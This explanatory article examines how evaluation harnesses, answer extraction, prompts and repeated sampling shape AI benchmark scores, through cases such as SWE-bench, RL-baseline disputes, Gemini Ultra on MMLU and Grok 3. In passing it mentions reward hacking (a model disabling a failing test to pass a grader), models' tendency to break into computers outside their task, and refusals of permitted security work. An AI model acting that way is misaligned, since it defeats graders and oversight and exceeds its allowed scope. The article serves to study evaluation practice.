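# Fair Harness Adaptation and Score Manipulation in AI Benchmarks

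## What a benchmark score measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading the results. Researchers use benchmarks to measure what artificial intelligence systems can do, and the public usually sees a single percentage beside a model's name. The model is nearly always a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. It cannot open a file, run a command or submit an answer by itself. Other software, called the evaluation harness, does these things for it. The harness is everything between a model and its reported score, including prompts, tools, memory, limits, answer extraction and grading.

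The scaffold is the part of the harness that supplies the model's instructions, tools, memory and retries during a task. Many writers use "harness" to mean only the scaffold. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the two, and adds that testing an "agent" (a model working in a loop, with tools, until it finishes) means testing the model and the scaffold together.

### One task from start to finish

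SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problem reports from open-source Python projects, and the model has to fix the code behind each one. The research group Epoch AI documents its own harness for the test on a page titled *SWE-bench Verified*, in enough detail for a reader to follow one report from start to finish.

The task text is the problem report. The harness puts it in a prompt, and someone has to choose what else to include. Epoch AI adds information about the code repository, a list of tools, a budget of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and an instruction not to modify the tests. It includes that instruction because the project's own tests decide the grade, and a model that renames a function may write sound code and still fail them. Many harnesses also use a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before the task. mini-SWE-agent is a deliberately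 small scaffold with a core loop of about 100 lines. Its system prompt requires exactly one block of commands per reply, and *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (Gulati, 2025) shows this in a complete transcript.

The tester then calls the model, choosing a temperature (how much chance enters into each word), a level of reasoning effort, and a provider (the company whose servers run the model). In a December 2025 newsletter, Epoch AI compared four popular code libraries on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test of 198 questions, and found four different prompts and default temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. Varying these for one open model moved its average between 74% and 80%. A rerun (the same model in the same harness on the same tasks, run again to measure chance variation) changed the average by about as much. Server faults had a larger effect. One provider did not receive the reasoning setting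 correctly, so the model scored the same at all three levels of effort.

The model then replies with an action, and the scaffold carries it out and returns the result. Epoch AI gives the model a command line and two tools for editing files. mini-SWE-agent gives it only a command line, and the scaffold searches the text of each reply for a command. If it finds none, or finds two separate blocks, it sends back an error message and the model tries again, though a stricter design could end the run there. The tester also chooses what the model can reach. Epoch AI cuts off the network and deletes the project history from after the problem report, because it contains the human programmers' fix. These precautions guard against leakage, in which task answers, or information specific to single tasks, reach the model through the harness or the environment.

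A language model retains nothing between calls, so the scaffold has to send the conversation history each time. Epoch AI's loop does this, which makes total token use grow with the square of the number of calls. On long tasks the history can become too long for the model to read, and many scaffolds summarise or drop old material. In its guidelines, METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists as failures both summaries that lose important information and untrimmed transcripts that grow too long. METR classes these as tradeoffs because a fix that helps on one set of tasks may hurt on another.

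Every run needs a stopping condition. In the transcript that Gulati reproduces, the model takes four replies to look through a directory, search it, write and run a script, and print an agreed phrase that means "finished". If it had not printed the phrase, a limit on steps or cost would have stopped it. Epoch AI's harness makes the model submit its work, finished or not, once it has used 2 million tokens, or 20 million of the cheaper tokens that the server has already stored. Few runs come near these limits. A tighter limit would penalize models that work slowly and check everything.

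Answer extraction is the step in which the harness finds the final answer in a model's output so that it can grade it. This is almost trivial for a coding task, where the edited code is the answer. On a test like GPQA-Diamond, the harness must find one letter in a page of reasoning, usually by matching a text pattern, and it can mark a correct answer wrong if the answer is in an unexpected form.

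The last step is grading. SWE-bench Verified runs the project's tests, and the repair succeeds if the failing tests now pass and no others break. Some benchmarks use a second language model as the grader, and the choice of grader can shift the score. Any automatic grader checks only what its designer thought to check, so a model may be able to satisfy it without doing the task the test was meant to measure, for instance by disabling a test that fails. This is called reward hacking. The final average also depends on which tasks are counted. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they do not run reliably on its machines.

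### Writing the harness into the score

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, write B(M, H) for the score of model M under harness H. They use H mainly to mean the scaffold, but it can also include the limits, the answer extraction and the grader. Reports of a score usually name M and leave out most of H. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) also objects that people present agent scores as properties of a model when the scores belong to a model and a harness together.

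The omission matters as soon as anyone subtracts one score from another. Suppose one developer reports B(M₁, H₁) and a rival reports B(M₂, H₂). The gap between them is

B(M₁, H₁) − B(M₂, H₂) = [B(M₁, H₁) − B(M₂, H₁)] + [B(M₂, H₁) − B(M₂, H₂)].

The bracket with H₁ throughout measures the difference between the models, and the bracket with M₂ throughout measures the difference between the harnesses. Nobody can separate the two from the published figures, because both brackets contain B(M₂, H₁), a score neither developer has reported. The harness difference can be large. Zhang and colleagues cite a case in which Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 45.9% to 55.4% on a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified when only the scaffold changed.

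Running M₂ under H₁ would show how the two models compare under H₁, but not under other scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a scaffold that makes the model check its own work, which should help an overconfident model more than a cautious one. The gap between the two models therefore depends on which scaffold the tester picks.

The number of attempts is also part of H. The simplest measure is pass@1, the share of tasks solved when each task gets one attempt. Repeated sampling makes several attempts at a task and chooses the final answer by vote or with a selector (a program or model that picks the most promising attempt). Suppose a model solves each task in a set with probability 0.75, independently on each attempt. Its pass@1 is 75%. With three attempts and a majority vote, at least two must be right, which happens with probability 0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25, or about 84%. If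 one success in three is enough, the score is called pass@3 and equals 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. If all three must succeed, it is 0.75³, or about 42%. Anthropic recommends this last measure for products whose customers expect the same result every time. The 98% needs more care than the others because someone has to recognise a correct attempt, and outside a benchmark there may be no answer key.

### Four questions for one number

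Each of those percentages is a correct answer to a different question. Most disputes about harnesses are about which question a score was supposed to answer. People commonly try to answer four questions with a single score.

A benchmark score can measure how models compare under equal conditions. Testers making this comparison want a standard harness, which is one fixed setup applied to every model. The maintainers of SWE-bench run all models through mini-SWE-agent and say they do not tune the setup to raise scores. They keep a separate leaderboard for systems of any design.

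A score can also measure how well a model does with the best known setup. This requires elicitation, which means working on prompts, tools and settings to bring out what a model can do. The two approaches can give very different scores. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) reports "low-elicitation" scores from one simple scaffold separately from "high-elicitation" scores from the best public ones. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, these were about 33% and 62.2%. The best public scaffolds were often designed using knowledge of the benchmark, for example with separate prompts for locating the bug and for writing tests.

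Elicitation of this kind is convincing only on held-out tasks, which nobody used while building or tuning the harness. Otherwise, the tuner may have fitted the harness to the quirks of the test. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, calls tuning on the reported tasks one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests using a handful of tasks for exploration and 70–80% for tuning, and holding out 20–30% that the evaluators do not look at until the end.

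A buyer, by contrast, wants to know how well a product works as sold. The right harness for measuring this is the product's own, with its ordinary settings, safety filters and usual number of attempts. A score from an elaborate research scaffold that no customer will run doesn't measure this, however well the scaffold brings out the model's abilities.

Governments and safety teams ask how much a model could do in the wrong hands, so for them the dangerous error is a score that is too low. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. METR counts a model's ethical refusals as spurious failures, which evaluators should fix before they settle on a score, because a little further training would probably remove them. In a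 test of the product as sold, though, the same refusals are part of what the customer gets. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says evaluators should try as hard to improve performance as a motivated bad actor would, but notes that there is no clear boundary, because some further improvement is always possible.

An invented example shows how the questions can have different answers. Two models, Alder and Rowan, are tested on 100 programs, each with a hidden security flaw. In a standard harness, with a command line and one attempt per program, Alder finds 40 flaws and Rowan finds 34. Rowan's developer then builds a harness with a debugger, five attempts per program and a selector that tries out each suspected flaw, and tunes the harness on other programs. With this harness, Rowan finds 58 flaws. The version of Rowan sold to customers makes one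 attempt, has no debugger and declines much security work, and it finds 21.

The 58 accurately measures Rowan's performance in its best known setup. Printed beside Alder's 40, it misleads readers who want to know which model is better, because Alder had neither the debugger nor the extra attempts. It also misleads customers, because Rowan scores 21 in the setup they will get. But a ministry worried about criminals stealing the model would badly underestimate the risk if it relied on the 21, and should treat even the 58 as a minimum. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* describes a similar real example, though it concerns what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that a model's measured tendency to break into computers outside its task could be more than a hundred times lower under the production harness and system prompt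 than in a research setup. The result is specific to one evaluation.

### Why no harness is neutral

Giving every model the same plain harness does not fully settle the comparison between them. Every harness has to use some format for calling tools and editing files, and developers train their models on particular formats, so the harness favours models trained on a format similar to its own.

The best evidence comes from *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026), which compared four open models, each with extra training for software work, across four scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified. Every model lost points on at least one scaffold it had not trained with. The most extreme case is SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B, which scored 52.6% in the OpenHands scaffold and 8.4% in OpenCode. OpenCode could not parse the model's tool-call format, so most runs contained no usable action. The model it was built from,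 without the extra training, scored 29.0% in OpenHands and 18.4% in OpenCode. A tester using only OpenHands would conclude that the extra training had added more than 20 points, while one using only OpenCode would conclude that it had done harm.

The OpenHands score for SWE-Lego was previously reported, while Thangarajah and colleagues ran the other three scaffolds themselves, so some of the drop may come from other differences in setup. They attribute the spread to the extra training because the untrained models varied less. Even so, the untrained model just mentioned fell to 8.0% in mini-SWE-agent, the barest scaffold of the four, which suggests that a minimal harness is not neutral either.

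Commercial developers are fairly open about the fit between model and tool. OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* recommends the company's own file-editing tool as a major way to improve performance, and Vaughan (2026), in *Codex Models in Third-Party Harnesses*, quotes the explanation that "the model has been trained to excel at this diff format". Epoch AI's harness includes both this style of tool and Anthropic's, because they are used with the leading coding models and other developers often adopt them. This choice is sensible, but it still suits some models better than others. *better models worse tools*, a programmer's post from July 2026, suggests that newer models may handle unfamiliar tools worse than their predecessors did, because training has given them stronger habits. That is one user's impression, but it fits with the finding in *Harness-Bench* (2026) that the best harness differs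 from model to model.

There is a case for fitting the harness to the model, since a poor fit can hide what the model is able to do. But according to Epoch AI's newsletter, customising the harness for each model risks optimising for the test itself and makes direct comparison difficult. A harness fitted too closely to the test can produce a score that the model's abilities do not support. The reader sees a higher score for the same model whether the change corrected a poor fit or inflated the result.

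## Mathematics tests: repairing how answers are read

Harness corrections are easiest to justify in answer extraction, because the model has already written its reply and the correction affects only how the software reads it. Mathematics tests depend heavily on this step, since models usually answer them in free text.

### How a program finds the answer

Suppose a problem asks how many minutes a tank takes to fill, the answer is 45, and a model ends its working with "The tank fills in 45 minutes, or 3/4 of an hour." Many mathematics harnesses check only the contents of `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a frame around the final answer. They mark this reply wrong because it has no box. A harness that takes the last number in the text extracts the 4 from 3/4 and also marks the reply wrong. Both rules can also give credit that a human reader would refuse. A model that always boxes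 an answer gets credit for a correct guess, even if its working led to a different answer. Under the last-number rule, a model that gives up on the problem is marked correct if the last number in its reply happens to be 45.

On multiple-choice tests, the harness searches for an option letter. A loose search can pick up the "A" that begins a sentence or the letter of an option the model was rejecting, while a narrow one misses answers in unexpected places. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) describes a real case from a set of school science questions. One model ended its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", and a later version of the model ended with a boxed B. Both answers were right, but an extractor that reads only the box marked only the second correct.

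Once the harness has an answer, it must check whether the answer matches the key. Exact text matching rejects 0.5 when the key has 1/2. An equivalence check compares values and removes most such errors, but a loose one may accept "3 × 15" from a model that never did the multiplication. The key can also be inexact. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a problem whose listed answer is 12.8, though the exact value is closer to 12.7. The untrained model answered 12.7 in 57.8% of 128 attempts and 12.8 in 6.3%, so a check with no tolerance would reject the more accurate answer in more than half of the attempts.

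A second language model can read the reply instead, and it handles unforeseen phrasing better. But it may solve the problem itself and credit an answer that the reply doesn't fully state, or it may reject a correct one. Lyu cites research in which fixed rules often scored models too low on multiple-choice questions, while extractors built on language models also made systematic errors.

### How formatting can look like reasoning

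These errors matter most when someone measures an improvement. Suppose a model solves 70 of 100 problems but writes only 55 of its right answers in the expected format. A strict parser scores it 55. Its developer then trains it further, but the training only teaches it to use the format every time. The same parser now scores it 70, and the developer could report the 15-point gain as better reasoning, although the model solves the same problems as before. A parser that could also read the model's other format would have scored it 70 both times.

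A standard harness does not prevent this, because the harness is the same before and after training. If the training also teaches the model to solve four more problems, the score rises from 55 to 74 with the strict parser and from 70 to 74 with the better one, so 15 of the 19 points the developer reports come from formatting.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a popular training method, makes this error likely. The model attempts many problems, a program checks each final answer against a key, and the training makes rewarded kinds of reply more common. The program can reward only answers it can find, so the model also learns to put its answers where the program looks for them.

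### Seven papers and their baselines

In May 2025 Chandak, Goel and Prabhu published *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, an essay on seven widely shared papers about reinforcement learning. Some of the papers reported that models improved even when the rewards were random or came from the model's own confidence. The essay criticizes the baselines, which are the scores before training. In most of the papers, these were well below the official figures or below those in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), which ran many models through one harness. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained one did in a better evaluation.

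Two of the seven show how much re-evaluating the baseline can matter. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, with several kinds of reward: rewards for correct answers, random rewards, and rewards for any reply that contained a filled box. Wang and colleagues trained models on a single problem, repeated many times. The scores below are percentages on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The re-evaluated baselines come from Hochlehnert and colleagues.

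| Training | Reported baseline | Re-evaluated baseline | After training | Reported gain | Gain over re-evaluated baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues, 7B model, correct rewards | 49.4 | 64.3 | 78.5 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Same model, random rewards | 49.4 | 64.3 | 70.8 | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Same model, rewards for a filled box | 49.4 | 64.3 | 63.2 | 13.8 | −1.1 |
| Wang and colleagues, 1.5B model, one problem | 36.0 | 51.7 | 73.6 | 37.6 | 21.9 |

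The most surprising claim in *Spurious Rewards* is that random rewards worked nearly as well as correct ones. Random rewards gave about three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards when measured against the reported baseline, but less than half when measured against the higher baseline.

The last column, however, mixes two harnesses. Chandak and colleagues compared published figures and did not rerun the trained models, which might also have scored higher in the second harness. Their evidence shows that the size of the gains is unknown, not that the gains are false. They also acknowledge a weakness in some comparisons, where the official baseline's prompt included worked examples and the trained model's did not. They argue that better reasoning should help more than a few examples.

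For the 7B model, the prompt made most of the difference. Shao and colleagues had used the model's default system prompt, which asks for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed answer. In an appendix, they tried the untrained model with other prompts. Hochlehnert and colleagues' prompt raised its score from 49.4% to 61.6%, about 12 of the 15 points between the two baselines. A prompt of meaningless Latin placeholder text raised it to 68.8%, two points below the model trained on random rewards.

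Better formatting explains only part of the gain in accuracy. The harness could read an answer in 78.9% of replies under the default prompt and 84.1% under the placeholder text. Assuming only readable answers can be marked correct, accuracy among them rose from about 63% to 82%. Shao and colleagues also doubt that format accounts for much of the difference.

The closest thing to a reply is *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by the Spurious Rewards team that accompanied the June 2025 version of its paper. The team accepts that baselines differ between papers because prompts do, but says its results hold across several prompts. In the paper, models trained with three of the prompts started with quite different scores and ended with similar ones. The team conjectures that training brings out most of the behaviour that a good prompt can, as well as other behaviour. That answers the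 criticism that the trained model is no better than a well-prompted one, but it also means that much of the headline gain depends on having started from a poor prompt.

Wang and colleagues also suspected that their own gain came from format correction, and tested this. Rewarding the model for any readable answer, right or wrong, raised its score from 36.0% to about 65%. Rewarding correct answers to the single problem added another 7.4 points. Putting a solved example in the prompt, without any training, gave a score of 59.0%. They conclude that much, but not all, of the gain is format correction.

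Another of their checks complicates the use of the word "format". They had a language model judge whether each reply contained the right answer anywhere, boxed or not. The untrained model scored 35.8% with the judge and 36.0% with the parser, so a more lenient parser would have changed almost nothing. About 40% of this model's replies ended in repetition, and the paper suggests this may have stopped it from reaching a final answer. A different prompt or different sampling settings might have helped. Hochlehnert and colleagues changed both, but nobody has separated the effects of the two changes for this model.

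Researchers still disagree about why random rewards help. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the apparent gains of the 7B model largely to adaptation to the prompt template, since training raised its score to about the level it reached with no template. The *Spurious Rewards* paper, in its 2026 conference version, still reports the original gains and attributes them to a quirk of the training algorithm that amplifies habits the model already had. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, regards the question as open and adds the possibility that the model had seen the test. Given 60% of each problem, the model could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model.

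### What survived a common harness

Running the untrained and trained models through one harness avoids the mixed comparison, and Hochlehnert and colleagues did this for many released models. They first measured how much scores vary for reasons unrelated to training. They ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a model's output. Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024, a competition test of 30 problems, each worth more than three points. Changing two sampling settings also moved scores, temperature by up to 15 points and top-p by up to 8. Running one model on five computing clusters moved its AIME score by up to 8 points.

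The effect of prompt format varied more between models. Models trained to follow instructions did best with a mathematics prompt inside their usual chat template. Models without that training, such as Qwen2.5-Math, may do better with no template. Changing the evaluation library, which supplies its own prompts and answer extraction, left one model's AIME 2024 score unchanged and lowered another's by 4.5 points.

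The re-evaluation used six mathematics tests, with ten seeds for the small tests and three for the others, and an extractor that checks whether expressions are equivalent. It tuned temperature and top-p separately for each model. This also treats the models equally, in the sense that each gets the same effort to find its best setting, but the scores are so noisy that luck partly determines which setting scores best.

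A good deal of the reported improvement remained after the correction. On MATH-500, the untrained 7B model scored 64.3%, and two versions other groups had trained with reinforcement learning scored 76.9% and 79.4%. The 1.5B model rose from 51.7% to 73.5%. These gains are close to the corrected ones in the table for correct rewards and for the single problem, which suggests that roughly half of the gains those papers reported were real, although the training methods differ. These results include no such check for random rewards.

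Other claimed gains held up less well. Most methods applied to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model that had already learned from a larger one's reasoning, gave no significant improvement. Open-RS1's developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points over that model, but in the common harness Open-RS1 scored 28.9% on AIME 2024 and the original model scored 28.7%. Only DeepScaleR, at 37.0%, showed robust gains across the tests. Several improvements on AIME 2024 also failed to carry over to the 2025 problems. Repairing the answer parser would not reveal this problem. For example, one method raised the 7B mathematics model from 20.7% to 30.7% on AIME 2024 but left it slightly lower on AIME 2025.

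### Changing only the extractor

Hochlehnert and colleagues changed the prompt, the sampling and the extraction together. Lyu isolated the effect of extraction by extracting answers twice from the same replies. The replies were to multiple-choice questions on subjects other than mathematics, and came from four 7B models, each tested before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Developers cite gains on such questions as evidence that mathematical training improves reasoning in general.

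Extractors copied from public evaluation code showed an average gain of 22.5 points. Lyu's own extractor, which accepts a clearly stated answer inside or outside the box, showed 4.0. So 82% of the apparent gain came from a change in where the models wrote their answers. On one pair and one test, whether scores improved at all depended on the extractor. Two extractors that read only the box showed a gain of 30.6 points, Lyu's showed 9.8, one that also accepts letters in the text showed 1.0, and one that looks for a line beginning "Answer:" showed a loss of 1.8.

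Lyu chose the prompts and applied some extractors to tests that their makers do not use them for, so the 82% is not an estimate for any published result. An independent reading of a sample of the replies by language models gave a share of 77%. The share was only 2.1% for the one larger pair with enough of a gain to analyse, a 32B model with a different training recipe, because the untrained model already boxed its answers when asked. Still, at least 13 of the 17 published results of this kind that Lyu surveyed came from reading answers out of generated text, so the same error could arise in them.

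The effect nearly vanished on mathematics itself. When Lyu's extractor could find an answer, the reply contained a box 96–97% of the time, both before and after training. This agrees with the results from the judge that Wang and colleagues used, and suggests that the low mathematics baselines came more from replies that reached no correct answer than from correct answers that the scorer missed. However, Lyu cites a 2026 study by Chang and colleagues, who found in their own training runs that most of the gain a strict scorer measured on the trained subject came from its scores moving closer to those of a lenient scorer.

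### When a repair is fair

A public leaderboard faced the same problem in April 2025, soon after Meta released two models called Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, began to accept "The best answer is A" as an answer on two multiple-choice tests. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), this raised Scout from 36 to 43 on the company's index and Maverick from 49 to 50. The index combined seven tests. If they had equal weight, Scout must have gained roughly 50 points across the two, so the old parser had been discarding a large number of correct answers. (Meta's customised entry on the LMArena leaderboard was a separate dispute.)

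The repair was right for Scout, since "The best answer is A" makes clear which option the model chose. Whether it was fair to the other models depends on whether Artificial Analysis also rescored them and looked for other phrases its parser was missing. The Decoder gives new scores only for the Llama models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now lists standardised evaluation of all models among its principles, which makes a Llama-only rule unlikely today but does not show what happened to the older scores in 2025. If a rival had lost marks for writing "Option A is correct", a repair prompted by complaints about Llama would not have corrected that rival's score.

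A repair is fair when the tester decides on it without regard to whom it helps and applies it to every model and every baseline, including scores already published. The first condition is harder to meet because people look for parser errors mostly when a score disappoints them. Blinding helps reduce this bias. The language models that checked Lyu's extractor saw the question, the options and one reply, but not the correct answer or which model had written the reply. Lyu also announced in advance that a share below 40% on the 32B pair would limit the finding to small models, and then reported the 2.1%.

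Applying the same rule to every model is necessary but not sufficient. The box-only parser favours a model that boxes its answers even when it is applied to both models in a pair. Lyu therefore compared models only where the extractor could find an answer in at least half of each one's replies, at rates no more than 20 points apart. Replies with no readable answer counted as wrong, because leaving them out could raise a model's score if they were mostly replies to hard questions. Even this extractor failed in a pilot on a Llama model, where training apparently led the model to give answers in a way the extractor could not read, and the measured score fell by 19 points. A tester who keeps the replies can catch such failures with little effort by scoring them again with a second extractor. Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to publish their models' replies for much the same reason.

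One objection to lenient parsing is that a model that leaves out a requested box has failed to follow an instruction, and a customer whose software reads only the box would get nothing. In the invented example, 55 is the right score for that customer. But it is a mistake to treat 55 as a measure of how many problems the model can solve, or to describe the rise to 70 as better reasoning.

Repairs to the prompt need more caution than repairs to the parser, because a new prompt changes what the model writes. A new parser can only find answers the model has already given, and anyone with the replies can check each answer it adds. The Latin placeholder text gave the untrained 7B model its best score of the five prompts, but Shao and colleagues found that other randomly chosen text did not always help. Someone who tries many prompts on the test and keeps the highest-scoring one has no misread answers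 to show that the prompt fixed a reading problem, only the higher score.

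## Gemini Ultra on MMLU: tuned prompts and repeated sampling

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with four options per question and 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law. For years, nearly every language model developer reported a score on it. The harness can change the score substantially, even though the right answer is always one of four letters. In 2023, the same open model could score 64% or 49%, depending on whose software ran the test. By the end of that year, Google and Microsoft had each claimed the record, using methods that asked the model every question many times.

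### Three programs for one test

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, ran a public leaderboard on which Meta's LLaMA scored far lower than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traces the gap to the code used to run MMLU. Three groups had written their own programs, and each program had a different rule for what counted as the model's answer.

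The rules differ because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token rather than directly choosing an option. The original program, from the University of California, Berkeley, compares the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and takes the highest, even if another token is more probable. Stanford's HELM, a collection of standard evaluations, takes the token the model would write. If that token is "Zygote", as in Hugging Face's example, the model gets no credit, though the original program might have marked it correct. The leaderboard used a third program, from the non-profit lab EleutherAI, which compared the probabilities of the complete options, such as "C. The second pharyngeal arch". It combined the probabilities of all the tokens in each option, so the result could depend on an option's length and wording as well as on whether it was correct.

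The prompts also differed slightly. One omitted the line naming the subject, for example, and two put "Question:" before the question. All three programs normally gave the model five worked examples first. These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Model | Original | HELM | EleutherAI, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
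| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

LLaMA-65B leads Falcon-40B by several points under the first two rules and trails it under the third. GPT-NeoX-20B scores near chance under the first two and clearly above it under the third. A weak model may assign a higher probability to the text of the right answer than to the text of the wrong ones without being able to match that text to its letter.

None of these rules is clearly wrong, so this case is harder to judge than one where a parser misses a correct answer. Hugging Face considered the rule with the highest average score because it would bring out the most ability, but worried that restricting a model to four letters helps weak models too much. It eventually moved the leaderboard to a new version of EleutherAI's program that matched the original. The old leaderboard had applied the same rule to every model. The error came from comparing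 its scores with those in Meta's paper because both were labeled "MMLU".

### Google's 32 answers per question

In December 2023, Google announced Gemini Ultra as the first model to exceed human experts on MMLU. Its technical report, *Gemini* (2023), lists a score of 90.04% for the model, compared with 89.8% for human experts and the previous record of 86.4%, held by OpenAI's GPT-4. Google obtained the 90.04% with a method it calls uncertainty-routed chain-of-thought.

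For each question, the model writes out its reasoning and an answer 32 times, with some randomness so that the answers can differ. If the most common answer has a large enough share of the 32, the harness submits it. Otherwise the harness discards all 32 and submits the answer the model gives without writing any reasoning, picking the most likely token at each step. With a threshold of 60%, for instance, the harness would submit B if 24 of the 32 answers were B, but would use the answer given without reasoning if 14 were B and 11 were C. Google set the threshold separately for each model, using a validation split (questions kept apart from the test).

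Google ran GPT-4 through the same method, and published scores under simpler ones:

| How the harness obtained each answer | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with five worked examples | 83.7 | 86.4 | GPT-4 by 2.7 |
| Single answer without written reasoning | 84.0 | 84.2 | GPT-4 by 0.2 |
| Vote of 32 | 85.0 | about 87.3 | GPT-4 by about 2.3 |
| Vote of 32 with a threshold | 90.04 | 87.29 | Gemini Ultra by 2.75 |

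Combining a method that scores 84% with one that scores 85% can give 90% if each does better on different questions. Suppose that, in an invented set of 100 questions, the 32 answers mostly agree on 80. On those 80, the vote gets 76 right and the single answer gets 70. On the other 20, the vote gets only 9 right and the single answer gets 14. The vote scores 85 overall and the single answer 84, but a harness that uses the vote for the first group and the single answer for the second scores 76 + 14 = 90. The threshold therefore helps a model whose 32 answers tend to disagree when its reasoning goes wrong. GPT-4 scored no higher with the threshold than with the vote alone.

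Google's comparison was fairer than its headline suggests. Google gave GPT-4 the same number of attempts as Gemini Ultra and a separate threshold, tuned neither threshold on the test questions, and printed the five-example scores, which were unfavourable to Gemini Ultra, in the same table. But GPT-4 led under three of the four methods, and Google took its headline score from the fourth, which it had devised itself. The 90.04% is good evidence of what Gemini Ultra can do in an elaborate setup, but weak evidence that it knew more than GPT-4.

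*Gemini* makes a less even comparison on MMMU, a test of college-level questions about images. Google reported a score of 62.4% for Gemini Ultra, more than five points above the previous best, using a vote over 32 sampled answers to each question. GPT-4V's 56.8% came from one attempt per question. Gemini Ultra scored 59.4% with one attempt, so more than half of its lead came from the vote. The table labels both methods, but the introduction gives only the 62.4% figure.

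Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which runs HELM, later started an MMLU leaderboard with simple, standard prompts and published every prompt and prediction. The center's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) cites Google's Gemini comparison as an example of the non-standard prompting that makes scores hard to compare.

### Microsoft tunes GPT-4

OpenAI's partner Microsoft replied within days with *Steering at the Frontier* (12 December 2023), which describes how Microsoft researchers adapted Medprompt, a prompting method they had built for medical questions. GPT-4 scored 86.4% with five worked examples. Medprompt raised this to 89.1% with five calls to the model per question and to 89.56% with 20. The researchers then added a simpler prompt and a procedure for choosing between the two sets of answers, partly by how confident the model seemed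 in each. This version, Medprompt+, scored 90.10%.

MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, so Microsoft's lead of 0.06 points over Google amounts to about eight questions and does not show that GPT-4 was the better model. But changing the harness raised GPT-4's score by nearly four points, and Microsoft said the whole effort, from prompt design to final scores, took "just a couple of days". Google had tested GPT-4 with a method designed around Gemini, and the gap disappeared once Microsoft used one designed around GPT-4.

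Medprompt+ also depended on GPT-4 confidence scores that Microsoft could read but the public interface did not yet provide, so an ordinary customer could not have reproduced the 90.10%. Microsoft used much simpler prompts on several other tests. On the MATH competition problems, for instance, GPT-4 scored 68.42% with no worked examples, while Google had reported 53.2% for Gemini Ultra with four.

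According to *From Medprompt to o1*, a later Microsoft study of medical questions, OpenAI's o1-preview without any special prompting mostly outperformed GPT-4 with Medprompt. Worked examples in the prompt, which had helped GPT-4, lowered o1-preview's performance. A harness that gave every model the same five examples would have put o1-preview at a disadvantage.

### More attempts, and a selector

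Google's December report also included a coding result that relied much more heavily on repeated sampling. AlphaCode 2 uses a version of Gemini Pro, the mid-sized model, further trained on competition programming. The system generates a very large number of candidate programs, filters them, groups similar ones and ranks what remains. A second trained copy of Gemini Pro scores the candidates to pick the most promising. On 77 problems from the contest site Codeforces, AlphaCode 2 solved 43%, compared with 25% for the original AlphaCode. *Gemini* reports that it did better than an estimated 85% of entrants.

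Here the search and the selector are a large part of the achievement, and Google gave the result its own name, so readers are unlikely to mistake 43% for Gemini Pro's single-attempt score. The selector also didn't need an answer key, so the system could work on a problem nobody had solved.

The scoring method was less visible in the dispute over Grok 3. In February 2025, xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reported that the model scored 93.3% on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems. The text labels the result "cons@64", meaning a vote across 64 attempts. xAI's chart showed Grok 3 and the smaller Grok 3 mini ahead of OpenAI's o3-mini-high. According to a news report on the Kowatek blog, OpenAI employees objected that the chart left out o3-mini-high's score with the same 64-sample vote.

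With a single attempt, the order was different. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* reports 77.3% for Grok 3 and 82% for Grok 3 mini, against 86.6% for o3-mini-high. The o3-mini-high score comes from MathArena, an independent testing site, so other differences in the harness may explain some of the gap. Voting over 64 attempts also reversed the order of xAI's own models, with Grok 3 mini scoring 90.8%, below the larger Grok 3.

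This can happen because the two scores measure different things. A vote of 64 almost always returns the model's most frequent answer, so the 93.3% is roughly the share of problems on which Grok 3's most frequent answer was right, however narrowly it beat the others. The 77.3% is the share of all attempts that were right. A model gains a lot from voting when it gives the right answer only slightly more often than any single wrong one, but almost nothing when its attempts at each problem are nearly all right or nearly all wrong.

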